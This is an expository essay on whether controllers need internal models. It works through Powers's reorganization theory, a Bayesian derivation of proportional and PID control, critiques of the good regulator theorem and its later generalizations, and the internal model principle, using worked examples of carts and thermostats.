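PCT attributes the controller's success to random rearrangement of control loops, which begins when vital quantities stray from their references. Powers called this reorganization and pictured it as random changes in the strengths of connections between nerve cells. Powers (2003), in *E-coli reorganization principle*, says that the theory needs "a very unintelligent system", because it has to work in a newborn that has no skills yet. Behaviourist theory holds that a reward makes the behaviour before it more likely, whereas Powers held that trouble causes change and success only lets the present arrangement continue.

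The obvious objection is that random changes would take far too long. Powers (2009) admits in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back* that for about twenty years the theory rested on the assumption that they would somehow work. He found a solution in a 1980 book about how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food.

*E. coli* can't steer. It swims in a straight line, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. But it can sense whether the concentration of a nutrient is rising or falling as it swims, and it tumbles sooner when the concentration is falling than when it is rising.

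A bacterium that turns at random can still reach food if it swims for longer when heading towards it. Suppose it can swim only towards the food or away from it, and picks one at random after each tumble. If runs towards the food last four seconds and runs away from it last one, the bacterium spends an average of four seconds in every five swimming towards the food and one swimming away. It therefore approaches at 60 percent of the speed it would manage if it could steer. Powers wrote a computer game in which the player moves a dot to a target using only the space bar, and each press sends the dot in a random direction. He reports that players get there, on average, at least half as fast as if they could head straight for it.

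In reorganization, the strengths of the connections take the place of the bacterium's position. Each strength drifts at its own steady rate as long as the error is shrinking. When the error grows, every rate changes at random. In one of Powers's models with only two parameters, this method was 50 to 70 times as efficient as jumping at random from one setting to another. He says the advantage grows rapidly with the number of parameters.

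He tested the method on a simulated arm with 14 joint angles, each with its own control system. At first, every system's output affected all 14 joints, so there were 196 weights and each system disturbed all the others. Each system then adjusted its own 14 weights according to whether its own error, averaged over a period much longer than a single movement, was rising or falling. By the end, most of the cross-connections had disappeared, and each system controlled its own joint without interfering with the rest. The simulation worked almost as fast when a single measure of the total error triggered changes in all 196 weights at once.

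Kennaway wrote the mathematical appendix to the book that describes this simulation. Powers credits Kennaway with first pointing out that the method lets a control system optimise itself with no knowledge of its environment. Powers adds that the environment must still have certain properties, though he didn't know which. One is presumably that a change which has just reduced the error will usually reduce it further if it continues, since the method relies on a falling error as a reason to continue. The method also slows down as the number of variables increases. Powers found it respectably fast at solving equations with as many as 50 variables, but a nervous system has far more connections. His simulations show that random tuning can work, but they are not evidence that people learn this way.

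Reorganization does learn from evidence in the critic's sense. The final weights suit the arm because rising and falling errors determined which changes lasted. But the system has no hypotheses about the arm, no probabilities, and no record of the directions it has tried, so it may choose the same bad one twice in a row. *Characterising the learning process in the Vector representation*, a text on PCT, compares a reorganizing control system to a winter leaf. Such leaves pile up in sheltered places without looking for them, because each one blows about until it reaches shelter.

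A controller can be tuned to its surroundings without beliefs or inference, provided something supplies the reference values that define error. In Powers's theory, evolution supplies them. The sailing pupils are a poor example of such tuning because they followed spoken instructions and improved within a few attempts. Pupils who varied their steering at random would probably have needed many more.

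### A Bayesian reasoner that becomes a proportional controller

Kennaway challenged the forum to derive a controller's output from hypotheses, prior probabilities and evidence. We can do this in full for a simple enough controller.

Put a cart on a bench and let x be its distance in centimetres from a mark at zero. Once a second, a sensor reports the position, the controller moves the cart by o centimetres, and a random jolt then shifts it:

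x(t+1) = x(t) + o(t) + jolt

p(t) = x(t) + sensor error

The jolts and sensor errors are all independent and normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 1 for the jolts and 2 for the sensor errors. The controller has to keep the average of x² as small as possible.

The hypotheses are the cart's possible positions. Before each reading, an ideal reasoner's beliefs about them form a normal distribution with mean m and variance V. After a reading of p, Bayes' theorem gives a new mean of

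m + K(p − m), where K = V/(V + 2)

This rule is a simple case of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a system from noisy readings. The number K, called the Kalman gain, sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. According to *Physical AI*, the filter is optimal if the system is linear and the noise has known variances, averages zero and is unrelated from one moment to the next. No other linear method then has a smaller average squared error, and if the noise and the starting state are also normally distributed, no nonlinear method does either.

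We can now follow the variance through one second:

1. The reading reduces the variance from V to (1 − K)V, which equals 2V/(V + 2).
2. The reasoner moves the cart by minus the new estimate, because any other move would leave the cart's expected position off the mark. This doesn't change the variance.
3. The jolt adds 1 to the variance.

Once this process has settled, the variance is the same before every reading, so

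V = 2V/(V + 2) + 1

This simplifies to V² − V − 2 = 0, and the only positive solution is V = 2. The Kalman gain is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

Since the reasoner always moves the cart to where it should be on the mark, m is zero before every reading. The new estimate is then 0.5p, and the best move is

o = −0.5p

This is the proportional rule o = c(r − p), with a reference of 0 and a gain of 0.5. If the sensor reads 3 centimetres, the reasoner attributes half of that to sensor error and moves the cart back by 1.5 centimetres. Earlier readings don't appear in the rule because the reasoner has already used them to move the cart. A device with no memory that multiplied each reading by −0.5 would therefore move the cart exactly as the ideal Bayesian reasoner does.

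The match is exact only after the process has settled. A reasoner who starts with no idea where the cart is uses gains of about 1, 0.6, 0.52 and 0.51 for the first four readings.

One can also reach the same rule without Bayes' theorem. With a fixed gain c between 0 and 2, the average of x² settles at (1 + 2c²)/(2c − c²):

| Gain | Average of x² |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.37 |
| 0.25 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
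| 0.75 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 3.00 |

An engineer who turned a knob and measured the error would end up with a gain near 0.5, and random reorganization probably would too. The finished controllers would all be the same, so nobody could tell from the device whether any reasoning had produced it. This supports Kennaway's point about screening off. But the Bayesian derivation explains why 0.5 works better than 0.25 or 1, which a description of the device does not. It also shows how the best gain depends on the noise. If the variance of the sensor's errors rises to 6, V settles at 3 and the best gain falls to a third.

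### What the derivation explains

One reader had anticipated this in 2009 by pointing to cricketers, who catch balls without knowing Newtonian mechanics, even though physics explains why their methods work. The reader thought of Bayesian reasoning as a standard for results, meaning that decisions, however they are made, should come as close as possible to those of an ideal reasoner with the same information. A controller can meet that standard by multiplying a number by −0.5.

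The derivation therefore answers Kennaway's challenge for this controller, but it doesn't show that the controller reasons. A change of sensor would test whether it does. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* proposed attributing a model to a system only if doing so leads to new predictions, as it does here. If someone secretly replaced the cart's sensor with the worse one, a reasoner who had allowed for such a change would notice that the readings had become more scattered and lower the gain towards a third, which would bring the average of x² to 3. The plain controller would keep its gain of 0.5, and the average would settle at 3.33.

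Another reader noticed that an ideal reasoner who is certain the noise will never change won't adjust the gain either, because Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability of zero. The test can therefore detect only a reasoner who allows that the noise might change.

### PID control as inference

The same kind of derivation can produce an integral term. Suppose the bench also tilts slowly back and forth, so that the cart slides a little every second. The reasoner now has to estimate both the cart's position and the amount it slides. Once the filter has settled, each reading changes both estimates by fixed fractions, K₁ and K₂, of the difference between the reading and the expected position. The reasoner again moves the cart to where it should be on the mark, so this difference is again just p. The estimate of the slide is therefore K₂ times the sum of all the readings so far, and the best move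 is

o = −K₁p − K₂Σp

This is a PID controller without its derivative term. It needs to remember only one running total. In the 2009 discussion, one reader suggested that the integral term stores part of what an ideal reasoner would know, and cited a textbook that derives PID controllers as the best solution to certain problems of this type.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derived the full PID rule differently. Their imagined agent works like the one they later used for the steam governor, but the sensor reading p replaces the arm angle and the reference r replaces the angle at which the arms settle. The agent also makes assumptions about how fast these quantities change, and it weights each prediction error by its precision, which is one divided by the variance the agent expects.

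As with the governor, the agent assumes so quick a return to r that it can reduce its errors only by acting until the reading matches r. Baltieri and Buckley also assumed that an action has the same effect on the reading, its rate of change and its acceleration. With e = r − p, this gives

do/dt = π₀e + π₁ de/dt + π₂ d²e/dt²

where π₀, π₁ and π₂ are the precisions of those three signals. Integrating both sides gives the PID rule, with π₀ as the integral gain, π₁ as the proportional gain and π₂ as the derivative gain.

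Baltieri and Buckley tried a version without the derivative term on a simulated cruise control with a target of 10 kilometres an hour. When a steady force began to push on the car, the controller brought the speed back to the target, although its model included no such force. They also let the controller tune its own gains by reducing the same weighted errors. In 20 simulated cars with random initial gains, this tuning reduced the total error after a disturbance but made the cars more sensitive to sensor noise. They compared the tuned cars only with the same cars before tuning, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with the tuning methods engineers normally use.

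The reasoner with the jolted cart had accurate beliefs about the cart, but the agent in active inference assumes that the car will return to the target speed by itself, which is false on a hill. Baltieri and Buckley describe such assumptions as the agent's desires. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent has to move a simulated block to a target. The agent's model contains an imaginary spring that pulls the block to the target, which makes its estimates of the block's position and velocity very inaccurate, but the block still reaches the target.

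In *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (2020), a single constant determines how strongly the goal biases the agent's estimate. When the constant is zero, the equations become a filter, which only estimates the state, and as it goes to infinity, they become a PID controller. So even when a PID controller is described in Bayesian terms, its success doesn't depend on accurate beliefs about the present state of the world, which is a problem for the view that successful action always requires such beliefs.

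The Bayesian description can still help a designer. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of a related theory of the brain, argues that the description exposes the assumptions implicit in PID control and gives engineers a principled way to add what they know about the system. The description misleads only when someone takes it as an account of what happens inside the device.

The steam governor shows how misleading it can be to describe a controller as an agent that makes inferences. To make their imaginary agent match Watt's machine, Baltieri and colleagues had to set the precision of its reading of the arm angle in inverse proportion to the flywheel's moment of inertia, which is its resistance to changes in speed. If you fit a heavier flywheel, the agent gives its reading less weight, although the arms measure the speed as accurately as before and the only real change is that the engine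 changes speed more gradually. Baltieri and colleagues compare taking such a description literally to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then applies the appropriate force.

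## Does the good regulator theorem prove that controllers need models?

Kennaway's first claim is that some working controllers contain no model of what they control. A proof that every good controller must contain such a model would refute it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), the engineer Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby announced such a proof. Designers had until then treated making a model as optional, but Conant and Ashby declared it compulsory. They added that a brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its surroundings. Psychologists and neuroscientists still cite the theorem to support this conclusion, but the proof establishes much less than its title suggests.

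### What the theorem is about

The theorem concerns three variables: the state of a system, S, the action of a regulator, R, and the outcome, Z, which depends on both. One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. S covers the bird's flight, the wind and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. In the proof, Conant and Ashby take as given how often each state occurs, and they describe a regulator by a table of the probability of each action in each state.

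Conant and Ashby considered several measures of success, such as whether the outcome falls within a set of good ones. They settled on entropy, because it works even for outcomes that one can only sort into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. The entropy of Z, in bits, is

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂[1/p(z)]

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z and the sum runs over all the outcomes. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero. If there are eight equally likely outcomes, it is 3 bits. The best regulator, by this measure, is the one that makes the entropy of Z as low as possible.

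Entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, not whether anybody wants it. If we record just hits and misses, a hunter's results have zero entropy whether the hunter always hits or always misses.

### The proof

Suppose that S is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, that R can also be 0, 1 or 2, and that

Z = S + R (modulo 3)

which means adding S and R and taking the remainder after dividing by 3. If the regulator always produces 0, the outcome is the same as S, and its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The rule R = −S (modulo 3) does much better:

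| S | R | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The outcome is now always 0, so the entropy is zero.

The proof starts from a regulator that is supposed to be the best possible and asks whether it could ever act at random.

1. Suppose that in one state it sometimes produces one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. In the example, it might follow the table except when S is 1, when it produces 2 half the time and 0 the other half. Z is then 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits.
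2. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a commoner one always lowers the entropy. The regulator in the example could do this by producing 2 every time S is 1, which brings the entropy down to zero.
3. So the original regulator was not the best possible. In any given state, all the actions of a best regulator must lead to the same outcome. This is the paper's main lemma.
4. If several actions lead to the same outcome, we can keep one of them and drop the others without affecting the entropy. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator.
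5. This regulator has exactly one action for each state, so R is a function of S.

The theorem proves only that the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

Their proof assumes that all the best regulators produce the same probabilities for Z. This is false even in the example, since the rule R = 1 − S keeps Z at 1 just as reliably. But the theorem still holds, and Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves it without this assumption.

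### A model that carries no information

Now suppose that the outcome depends on the regulator alone, so that Z = R. The best regulator then produces the same action every time, whatever the system is doing. A constant is a function of S, so this regulator meets the paper's definition of a model. Yet its action carries no information about S, so it would fail even SilasBarta's definition, by which a freezing puddle has a model of the weather. A regulator that copied the system perfectly, with R = S, would be as bad as possible, with an outcome entropy of 1.58 bits.

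The rule R = −S looks more like a model, because you could work out the state from the action. Suppose S is the position of a cart on a bench, R is the distance the controller moves it, and Z is where it ends up. The rule then moves the cart back by its distance from the mark, which is the proportional rule o = c(r − p) with a reference of 0 and a gain of 1. Kennaway's standard example of a controller without a model therefore counts as a model under the theorem, and neither side is wrong about how it works.

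Conant and Ashby knew that they were choosing a definition. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, relief maps with exaggerated mountains, and subway maps that get only the connections right, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They then turned to the mathematical idea of isomorphism, or sameness of structure, and found about as many versions of it as there were kinds of model. They conceded that it might seem "one could make practically any assertion one likes" and then make it true by adjusting the definitions. They answered, reasonably, that this particular definition picks out a case worth stating. But a reader who knows only the title will suppose that "model" means something like the replica of the cathedral.

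### Every, good and regulator

The title also goes beyond the proof because it isn't true of every optimal regulator. Suppose R in the first example can also be 3, 4 or 5, which have the same effects as 0, 1 and 2. A regulator that picks at random between 2 and 5 whenever S is 1 still keeps Z at 0, but its action is no longer a function of S. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators are just as successful and aren't models, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. Complexity here means only randomness, so a controller with a million parts counts as simple if it always does the same thing in the same state.

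The theorem also doesn't apply to regulators that are good but not optimal. The proof shows that any regulator with the wrong kind of randomness could do better, which is a contradiction only if the regulator was already the best possible. A thermostat that lets the room drift between 20 and 21 degrees is good enough for most households, but it doesn't minimise the entropy of the temperature, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

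Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, found another mismatch between the paper's diagram and its mathematics. In the diagram, a disturbance affects both the system and the regulator, which has to respond to whatever it can detect. In the proof, the regulator's action may depend on the system's state in any way, so the regulator in effect receives the state itself and does not have to reconstruct it. It would count as a model even if it only passed its input on as its output, which Wentworth calls "rather silly".

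Wentworth repairs this by supposing that the regulator receives some other data, from which one could work out the state exactly. The proof still holds, and the best regulator then behaves as if it had worked out the state and thrown the data away. This result is more interesting, but it describes only behaviour, since a regulator could follow a rule that leads straight from data to action and never work out the state. Wentworth called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics, and went on to prove a different theorem, about regulators that must store information for many possible tasks.

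Others had trouble finding out what the theorem was. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on the paper in 2016 and guessed at its core instead. A comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes him, along with someone on a question-and-answer site who had read that the theorem was as important to control theory as Einstein's work was to physics. That person asked whether anyone had a rigorous proof, and nobody had replied. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022), a blog post by another frustrated reader, judges the main result correct but trivial. This seems right. The five steps above are sound, and the problem is what people take them to show.

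### Ashby's ranking of error control

Kennaway's examples all work by feedback, which Conant and Ashby call error-controlled regulation. They write that it is "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to cause-controlled regulation, their name for feedforward, because some of the disturbance has to get through before the regulator can respond. The entropy of the outcome can therefore never reach zero with error control, whereas with cause control it can in principle.

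Conant and Ashby use a cow as their example. A centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools. But if an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature there rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before the blood can cool. Conant and Ashby conclude that the error-controlled reflex is normally only a reserve, and that higher organisms evolve towards responding to the causes of errors.

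Conant and Ashby are right that feedback can't be perfect. The cart on the treadmill has to slip a little before its motor speeds up, and an integral term only brings it back afterwards. But they compare real feedback with ideal cause control, which reaches zero entropy only if the regulator senses every disturbance and responds to each by exactly the right amount. When the cart relied on measuring the belt's speed, a small measurement error made it drift steadily away from its mark. Even the cow example doesn't quite support ranking cause control above feedback. The cow's blood got warmer in the cold wind, so the skin's response was too strong, and something that senses blood temperature has to correct the excess.

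It is also unclear how far the theorem covers feedback. After ranking the two methods, Conant and Ashby say they will consider the cause-controlled kind from then on, though much of what they say will also hold for feedback. After the proof, they say the theorem applies equally well to both. Kennaway maintains that all of control theory falls outside its scope.

A single moment of a feedback loop fits the theorem. Let S be the temperature of the room now, R the heat that the boiler supplies over the next minute, and Z the temperature at the end of it. But Z then becomes the new S, so how often each state occurs depends on the regulator, whereas the proof holds these frequencies fixed when it compares regulators. With the jolted cart on the bench, for example, a gain of 0.1 left the cart's positions far more spread out than a gain of 0.5 did. So the theorem can show which action is best for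 a given spread of positions, but it doesn't cover the loop that produces the spread.

An ordinary thermostat doesn't fit the theorem's conclusion. At 20.5 degrees the boiler may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room last crossed, so the action isn't a function of the temperature alone. Conant and Ashby allow their variables to depend on earlier times, so one could count the recent past as part of S. That would make the action a function of S, but only because S would then include whatever the switch depends on.

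Ashby's best-known book, *Design for a Brain*, had shown Powers how one might apply feedback to behaviour on a grand scale. But in *Underpinnings of PCT; Systems Theory and PCT*, a message to the PCT email list, Powers (1994) wrote that Ashby's drive for generality was premature and rested on "only a sketchy understanding of control systems". Powers said he had learned the subject from engineers and the pioneers of analogue computing. In an earlier message to the same list, collected in *Posts on Cybernetics and Systems Theory*, he recalled that his support among cyberneticists faded once they realised he didn't accept Ashby's conclusions about control theory.

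Neither message addresses Ashby's argument about error control, so they show what Powers thought but do little to rebut the argument. His more general warning is more useful. He wrote that a proof can show that a theory follows from its premises, but not that the premises fit the real world. He compared very general theories to a forecast that there will be weather tomorrow, which is always right but earns no credit. He applied the same standard to his own work. He had found one kind of system that produces control, but he said nobody knew whether a quite different kind might do it equally well.

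### A version for regulators that can't see everything

Harwood's version of the theorem removes the assumption that the regulator has perfect information. The regulator receives an observation that may not fully reveal the system's state, and chance may also affect the outcome. He proves that the best regulator, if it contains no unnecessary randomness, still produces a single action for each observation. If two observations imply the same probabilities for the system's state, they lead to the same action. The regulator therefore behaves as if it used Bayes' theorem to calculate those probabilities and acted on them alone.

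In the jolted cart example, X is the sensor's reading, S is the cart's actual position, and Z is its position after the next move and jolt. The ideal Bayesian reasoner and the device that multiplies each reading by −0.5 make the same moves, so the theorem applies equally to both. Harwood describes his own theorem, the original and Wentworth's first repair as behavioural, meaning that they relate inputs to outputs and imply nothing about a regulator's internal structure except that it can produce that behaviour.

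In the discussion below Harwood's post, Kennaway asked for a practical example of a system that the original theorem describes, and listed what had stopped him from thinking of one. The theorem leaves out time. The regulator can't sense the outcome it is supposed to regulate, and the outcome has no effect on the system. Only the influences in the diagram act on the outcome, whereas in practice there are always others. Finally, low entropy requires a narrow range of outcomes but doesn't specify where that range should be.

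Harwood replied that the theorem describes a toy model and that he doubted it had much use in practical control. He was interested in the theory of agents, where low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal even if it isn't sufficient. A thermostat could average 25 degrees by letting the temperature vary evenly between −25 and 75, but a better one would keep it in a narrow range. Kennaway answered that reaching the goal is what matters, since a worse thermostat could keep the temperature in an equally narrow range around 40.

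On unmodelled disturbances, Harwood pointed out that his own version allows for influences the regulator can't see. This answers Kennaway's objection as stated but not the underlying difficulty, which is that the probabilities of these hidden disturbances still help determine which regulator is best. A thermostat maker sells the same device for draughty cottages and crowded offices without specifying how often anyone will open a window. Without those probabilities, the optimal thermostat is undefined, so the theorem doesn't apply.

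### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that Conant and Ashby didn't prove the claim in their title. They also note that artificial life researchers have built many simple agents that perform tasks apparently without a model. Their own theorem covers every good regulator, including these agents, but the model it describes depends partly on the observer.

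In the setup used by Virgo and colleagues, the agent and its environment change in discrete steps, with no randomness. At each step the agent's state determines its action, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. An observer decides which combinations of agent and environment states count as success, and these form the good set. A set of combinations is forward-closed if the system can never leave it once inside. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a nonempty forward-closed set, which they call a regulating set.

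A thermostat with thresholds of 20 and 21 degrees makes a convenient test. Suppose that the room warms by half a degree per step when the heating is on and cools by half a degree when it is off, and that success means staying between 20 and 21. Four combinations form a regulating set:

| Switch now | Room now | Room next | Switch next |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 20 | 20.5 | On |
| On | 20.5 | 21 | Off |
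| Off | 21 | 20.5 | Off |
| Off | 20.5 | 20 | On |

Each row leads to another row, so the system cycles through these four for ever.

The observer derives the belief map directly from the table, by listing the states of the environment that occur with each state of the agent in the regulating set and treating each list as what the agent believes in that state. The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 20 or 20.5 degrees when the switch is on, and at 20.5 or 21 when it is off.

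These beliefs must also change sensibly. Suppose the switch is on. Someone who knew that the room was at 20 or 20.5, and that the heating would add half a degree, would expect 20.5 or 21 next. If the sensor then reads 21, that person concludes the room is at 21. The thermostat switches off, and its new list, 20.5 or 21, includes the right answer. The list is vaguer than necessary, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. They require only that the belief map be consistent, meaning that the new list never excludes a state that the old list, the action and the reading leave possible.

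They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way, with consistent beliefs according to which its goal is always met. The proof is short because the two conditions are the same. Staying in the regulating set means that the environment's next state is always on the list for the agent's next state.

The beliefs therefore depend on the room as well as the thermostat. If a new boiler warms the room by a whole degree per step, the combination of "on" and 20.5 drops out of the regulating set, because it would lead to 21.5. The observer must then say that the thermostat, whenever it is on, is certain that the room is at exactly 20 degrees, even though the thermostat itself has not changed. Virgo and colleagues can accept this, since they say that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system, although the patterns that make the interpretation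 possible are real.

They test the idea on a doorstop, which has only one state and does nothing. If its goal is to keep a door open, it is a good regulator, and under the theorem it has the belief that the world is in one of the states in which the door stays open. The belief never changes, because if it is true now it will be true at the next step. At the other extreme, they imagine a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The list of possibilities that an observer attributed to the detective would shrink as the case went on, and would reflect what the detective really knew.

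Virgo and colleagues accept the doorstop's trivial model because any theorem about every good regulator has to account for doorstops somehow. Earlier theorems needed extra assumptions that limited what they covered. Theirs covers every good regulator but allows some of the models to be empty. Having a model in this sense therefore doesn't tell you much about a device, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building one. They leave open how to measure how trivial a model is. A thermostat's model must be nearly as trivial as the doorstop's, since a thermostat's beliefs can take only two values.

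The theorem therefore makes precise the kind of implicit model that Baltieri, who co-wrote it, had earlier found for the steam governor. It supports the claim by Kennaway's critics that every successful controller can be described as if it had beliefs, but it doesn't identify any part of the controller that holds them. It also covers only systems without chance so far, so it doesn't yet apply to the jolted cart, and Virgo and colleagues say that the way to extend it is not obvious.

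### Models as shared information

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) looks for the model in the information that a controller shares with its surroundings. He measures information by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A thousand zeros have a very low complexity, while the results of a thousand coin tosses will almost certainly need a program of about 1,000 bits, because the program has to list them.

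Ruffini treats the world, W, and the regulator, R, as two programs that exchange signals. The information they share is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

where K(W,R) is the length of the shortest program that describes both. If M is above zero, someone who already has a description of the regulator can describe the world more briefly, and Ruffini says that the regulator contains a model of the world.

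This definition resembles SilasBarta's, but it applies to single objects as well as to quantities that vary, so it can handle Archy's table of ones and minus ones, which SilasBarta's could not. A description of Archy's body would be shorter for someone who had the table. A lock would also be easier to describe to someone who had the key, so by this definition a key contains a model of its lock.

To measure success, Ruffini compares a record of the world's output with the regulator on and another with it off. The gap, Δ, is the complexity of the second record minus that of the first. If a thermostat turns an irregular series of temperatures into a regular one, the gap is positive. His main theorem is that, given the record with the regulator on, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

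C × 2^M × 2^(−Δ)

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this limit. Ruffini concludes that when the gap is large, the regulator almost certainly shares a good deal of information with the world.

The theorem doesn't assume linear systems or perfect control, unlike the internal model principle, a separate result about cancelling disturbances completely. But it requires the world and the regulator to form a closed system without randomness, so W has to include a program for the weather. It also assumes that, before any evidence, a program's probability halves with every extra bit of length. Someone who knows how factories make thermostats has better information than that. No algorithm can calculate K for every string, so in practice a researcher has to use a file compressor such as gzip, which gives only an upper limit on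 K.

More seriously, the conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 20 and 21 degrees all winter, and a logger records the temperature every hour, rounded down to a whole degree. With the heating working, the record is "20" over and over, which a short program can print. With the heating off, the record follows the weather and might take thousands of bits. The thermostat's rule would fit into perhaps a hundred bits, and a regulator can't share more information than it contains. So M falls short of Δ by thousands of bits, even though the thermostat works.

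The formula does give this pair a minute probability, but only because W specifies one exact winter out of an astronomical number of possible ones. Likewise, any exact sequence of a thousand coin tosses has a probability of 2^(−1000), yet every run of a thousand tosses produces one. To show that regulators with little shared information are unlikely as a group, Ruffini would have to add up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain one. There are enough possible winters for that sum to be large, so a big gap is mostly evidence that the weather is complicated.

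Ruffini's account of the thermostat is more modest than his general conclusion. He says that a simple on/off thermostat contains a very compressed model, made up of the facts that heating raises the temperature, that rooms warm slowly and that the weather seldom changes fast. He also denies that a regulator must contain a working copy of the world. Kennaway could agree with that, but he would say that the facts about heating and rooms are in the designer's head, not in the thermostat.

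## Does perfect cancellation require a model of the disturbance?

The internal model principle, a result from control engineering, bears more directly on Kennaway's thermostats and cruise controls than the good regulator theorem does, because it is about feedback. Its best-known form comes from the control theorists Murray Wonham and Bruce Francis, who gave it its usual name in the 1970s. *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) concerns controllers that remove their error completely and continue to do so when the plant changes. According to the principle, such a controller must contain a part that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. This part must be able to hold a constant value if the disturbance is constant, or oscillate at the same frequency if the disturbance oscillates.

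### A steady belt

The cart on the treadmill, with its proportional gain of 5, obeys

dp/dt = 2·o + d

and rests 0.4 centimetres short of its mark when the belt carries it back at 4 centimetres a second. It can't rest on the mark, because an error of zero would produce zero volts.

An integral term removes the offset without a higher proportional gain. With e = r − p, the new rule is

o = 5e + 12.5∫e dt

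If the cart is on its mark when the belt starts, its error after t seconds is 4te^(−5t) centimetres. The cart slips back by 0.29 centimetres in the first fifth of a second, then recovers to within 0.03 centimetres of the mark after one second. Meanwhile the integral term climbs from 0 to 2 volts, just enough to drive the cart forwards as fast as the belt carries it back. With wheels half the size, the term would settle at 4 volts and the offset would still vanish.

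The integral term can also increase the error. If the belt suddenly reverses, the integrator is still supplying 2 volts in the old direction, and the cart runs 0.59 centimetres past its mark. With proportional control alone, the cart never strays more than 0.4 centimetres, whatever the belt does within the same speed limit. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* gives a similar example of a car that can't hold 60 going up a hill and then does 80 going down.

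### A swinging belt

When the belt swings back and forth with d = 4 sin t, completing a cycle about every six seconds, the proportional cart swings 0.40 centimetres to either side of its mark. Adding the integral term reduces this only to 0.15 centimetres. Some error remains because the motor's voltage has to keep changing to cancel the belt's motion, and an integrator's value changes only while there is an error.

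What the cart needs is a part that keeps changing when the error is zero. Two stored numbers, u and v, are enough:

du/dt = 5e − v

dv/dt = u

o = 5e + u

Engineers write this extra term as 5s/(s² + 1), where s stands for taking the rate of change. When the error is zero, u and v keep oscillating forever at 1 radian per second. An error changes the size and timing of the oscillation until u equals −2 sin t, which cancels the belt exactly and leaves no error.

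The table gives the cart's greatest distance from its mark, in centimetres, once it has settled. The belt's top speed is 4 centimetres a second in every case.

| Controller | Steady belt | 1 radian per second | 2 radians per second | 10 radians per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| With integral term | 0 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| With oscillator term | 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

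Each extra term perfectly cancels one kind of signal. The oscillator doesn't help against a steady belt and hardly helps at 2 radians per second, where the simple integrator does better. Against the fastest belt, both extra terms make the cart perform slightly worse. Together, the two terms can cancel the effect of a belt that runs steadily with an added swing at 1 radian per second. The oscillator doesn't have to be tuned exactly to be useful, since a belt that swings 5 percent faster than the oscillator moves the cart by only 0.04 centimetres.

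### Why the controller has to generate the signal

The core of the proof is to suppose that the cart stays exactly on its mark while the belt swings. The motor must then produce a voltage that swings in step with the belt. The controller's only outside input is the error, which stays at zero, so the pattern can't come from there and the controller must generate it.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a general version that assumes only that the system moves in steps from one state to the next. He calls whatever generates the disturbances and references the exosystem. While the error is zero, the controller runs on its own, and the proof shows that its states then follow one another in the same pattern as the exosystem's. The proof also requires that someone watching only the controller could eventually work out the exosystem's state. *The Internal Model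 Principle*, a blog post that explains the proof in plain terms, treats this condition as a rule for labelling, under which two states of the world count as one if the difference between them never affects the controller.

The requirement to keep working when the plant changes is needed to exclude rules that are tuned to a single plant. A designer who knew the belt's speed and the size of the wheels could use the rule o = 5e + 2, which puts the cart exactly on its mark with no integrator. With wheels half the size, the cart would rest 0.4 centimetres short. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, mentions a simpler case, a system that the disturbance never affects. It has no error and needs no model, so every version of the principle must add some condition to exclude it. Sontag's condition is that sudden changes in the disturbance must show up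 in the controlled variable, as they do on the treadmill.

Wonham also argues that perfect control of this robust kind requires error feedback as well as an internal model. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* derives the same two requirements. This corrects Conant and Ashby, who ranked feedback below feedforward because feedback always lets some of the disturbance through. With a suitable internal model, a disturbance of the expected kind gets through only at the start.

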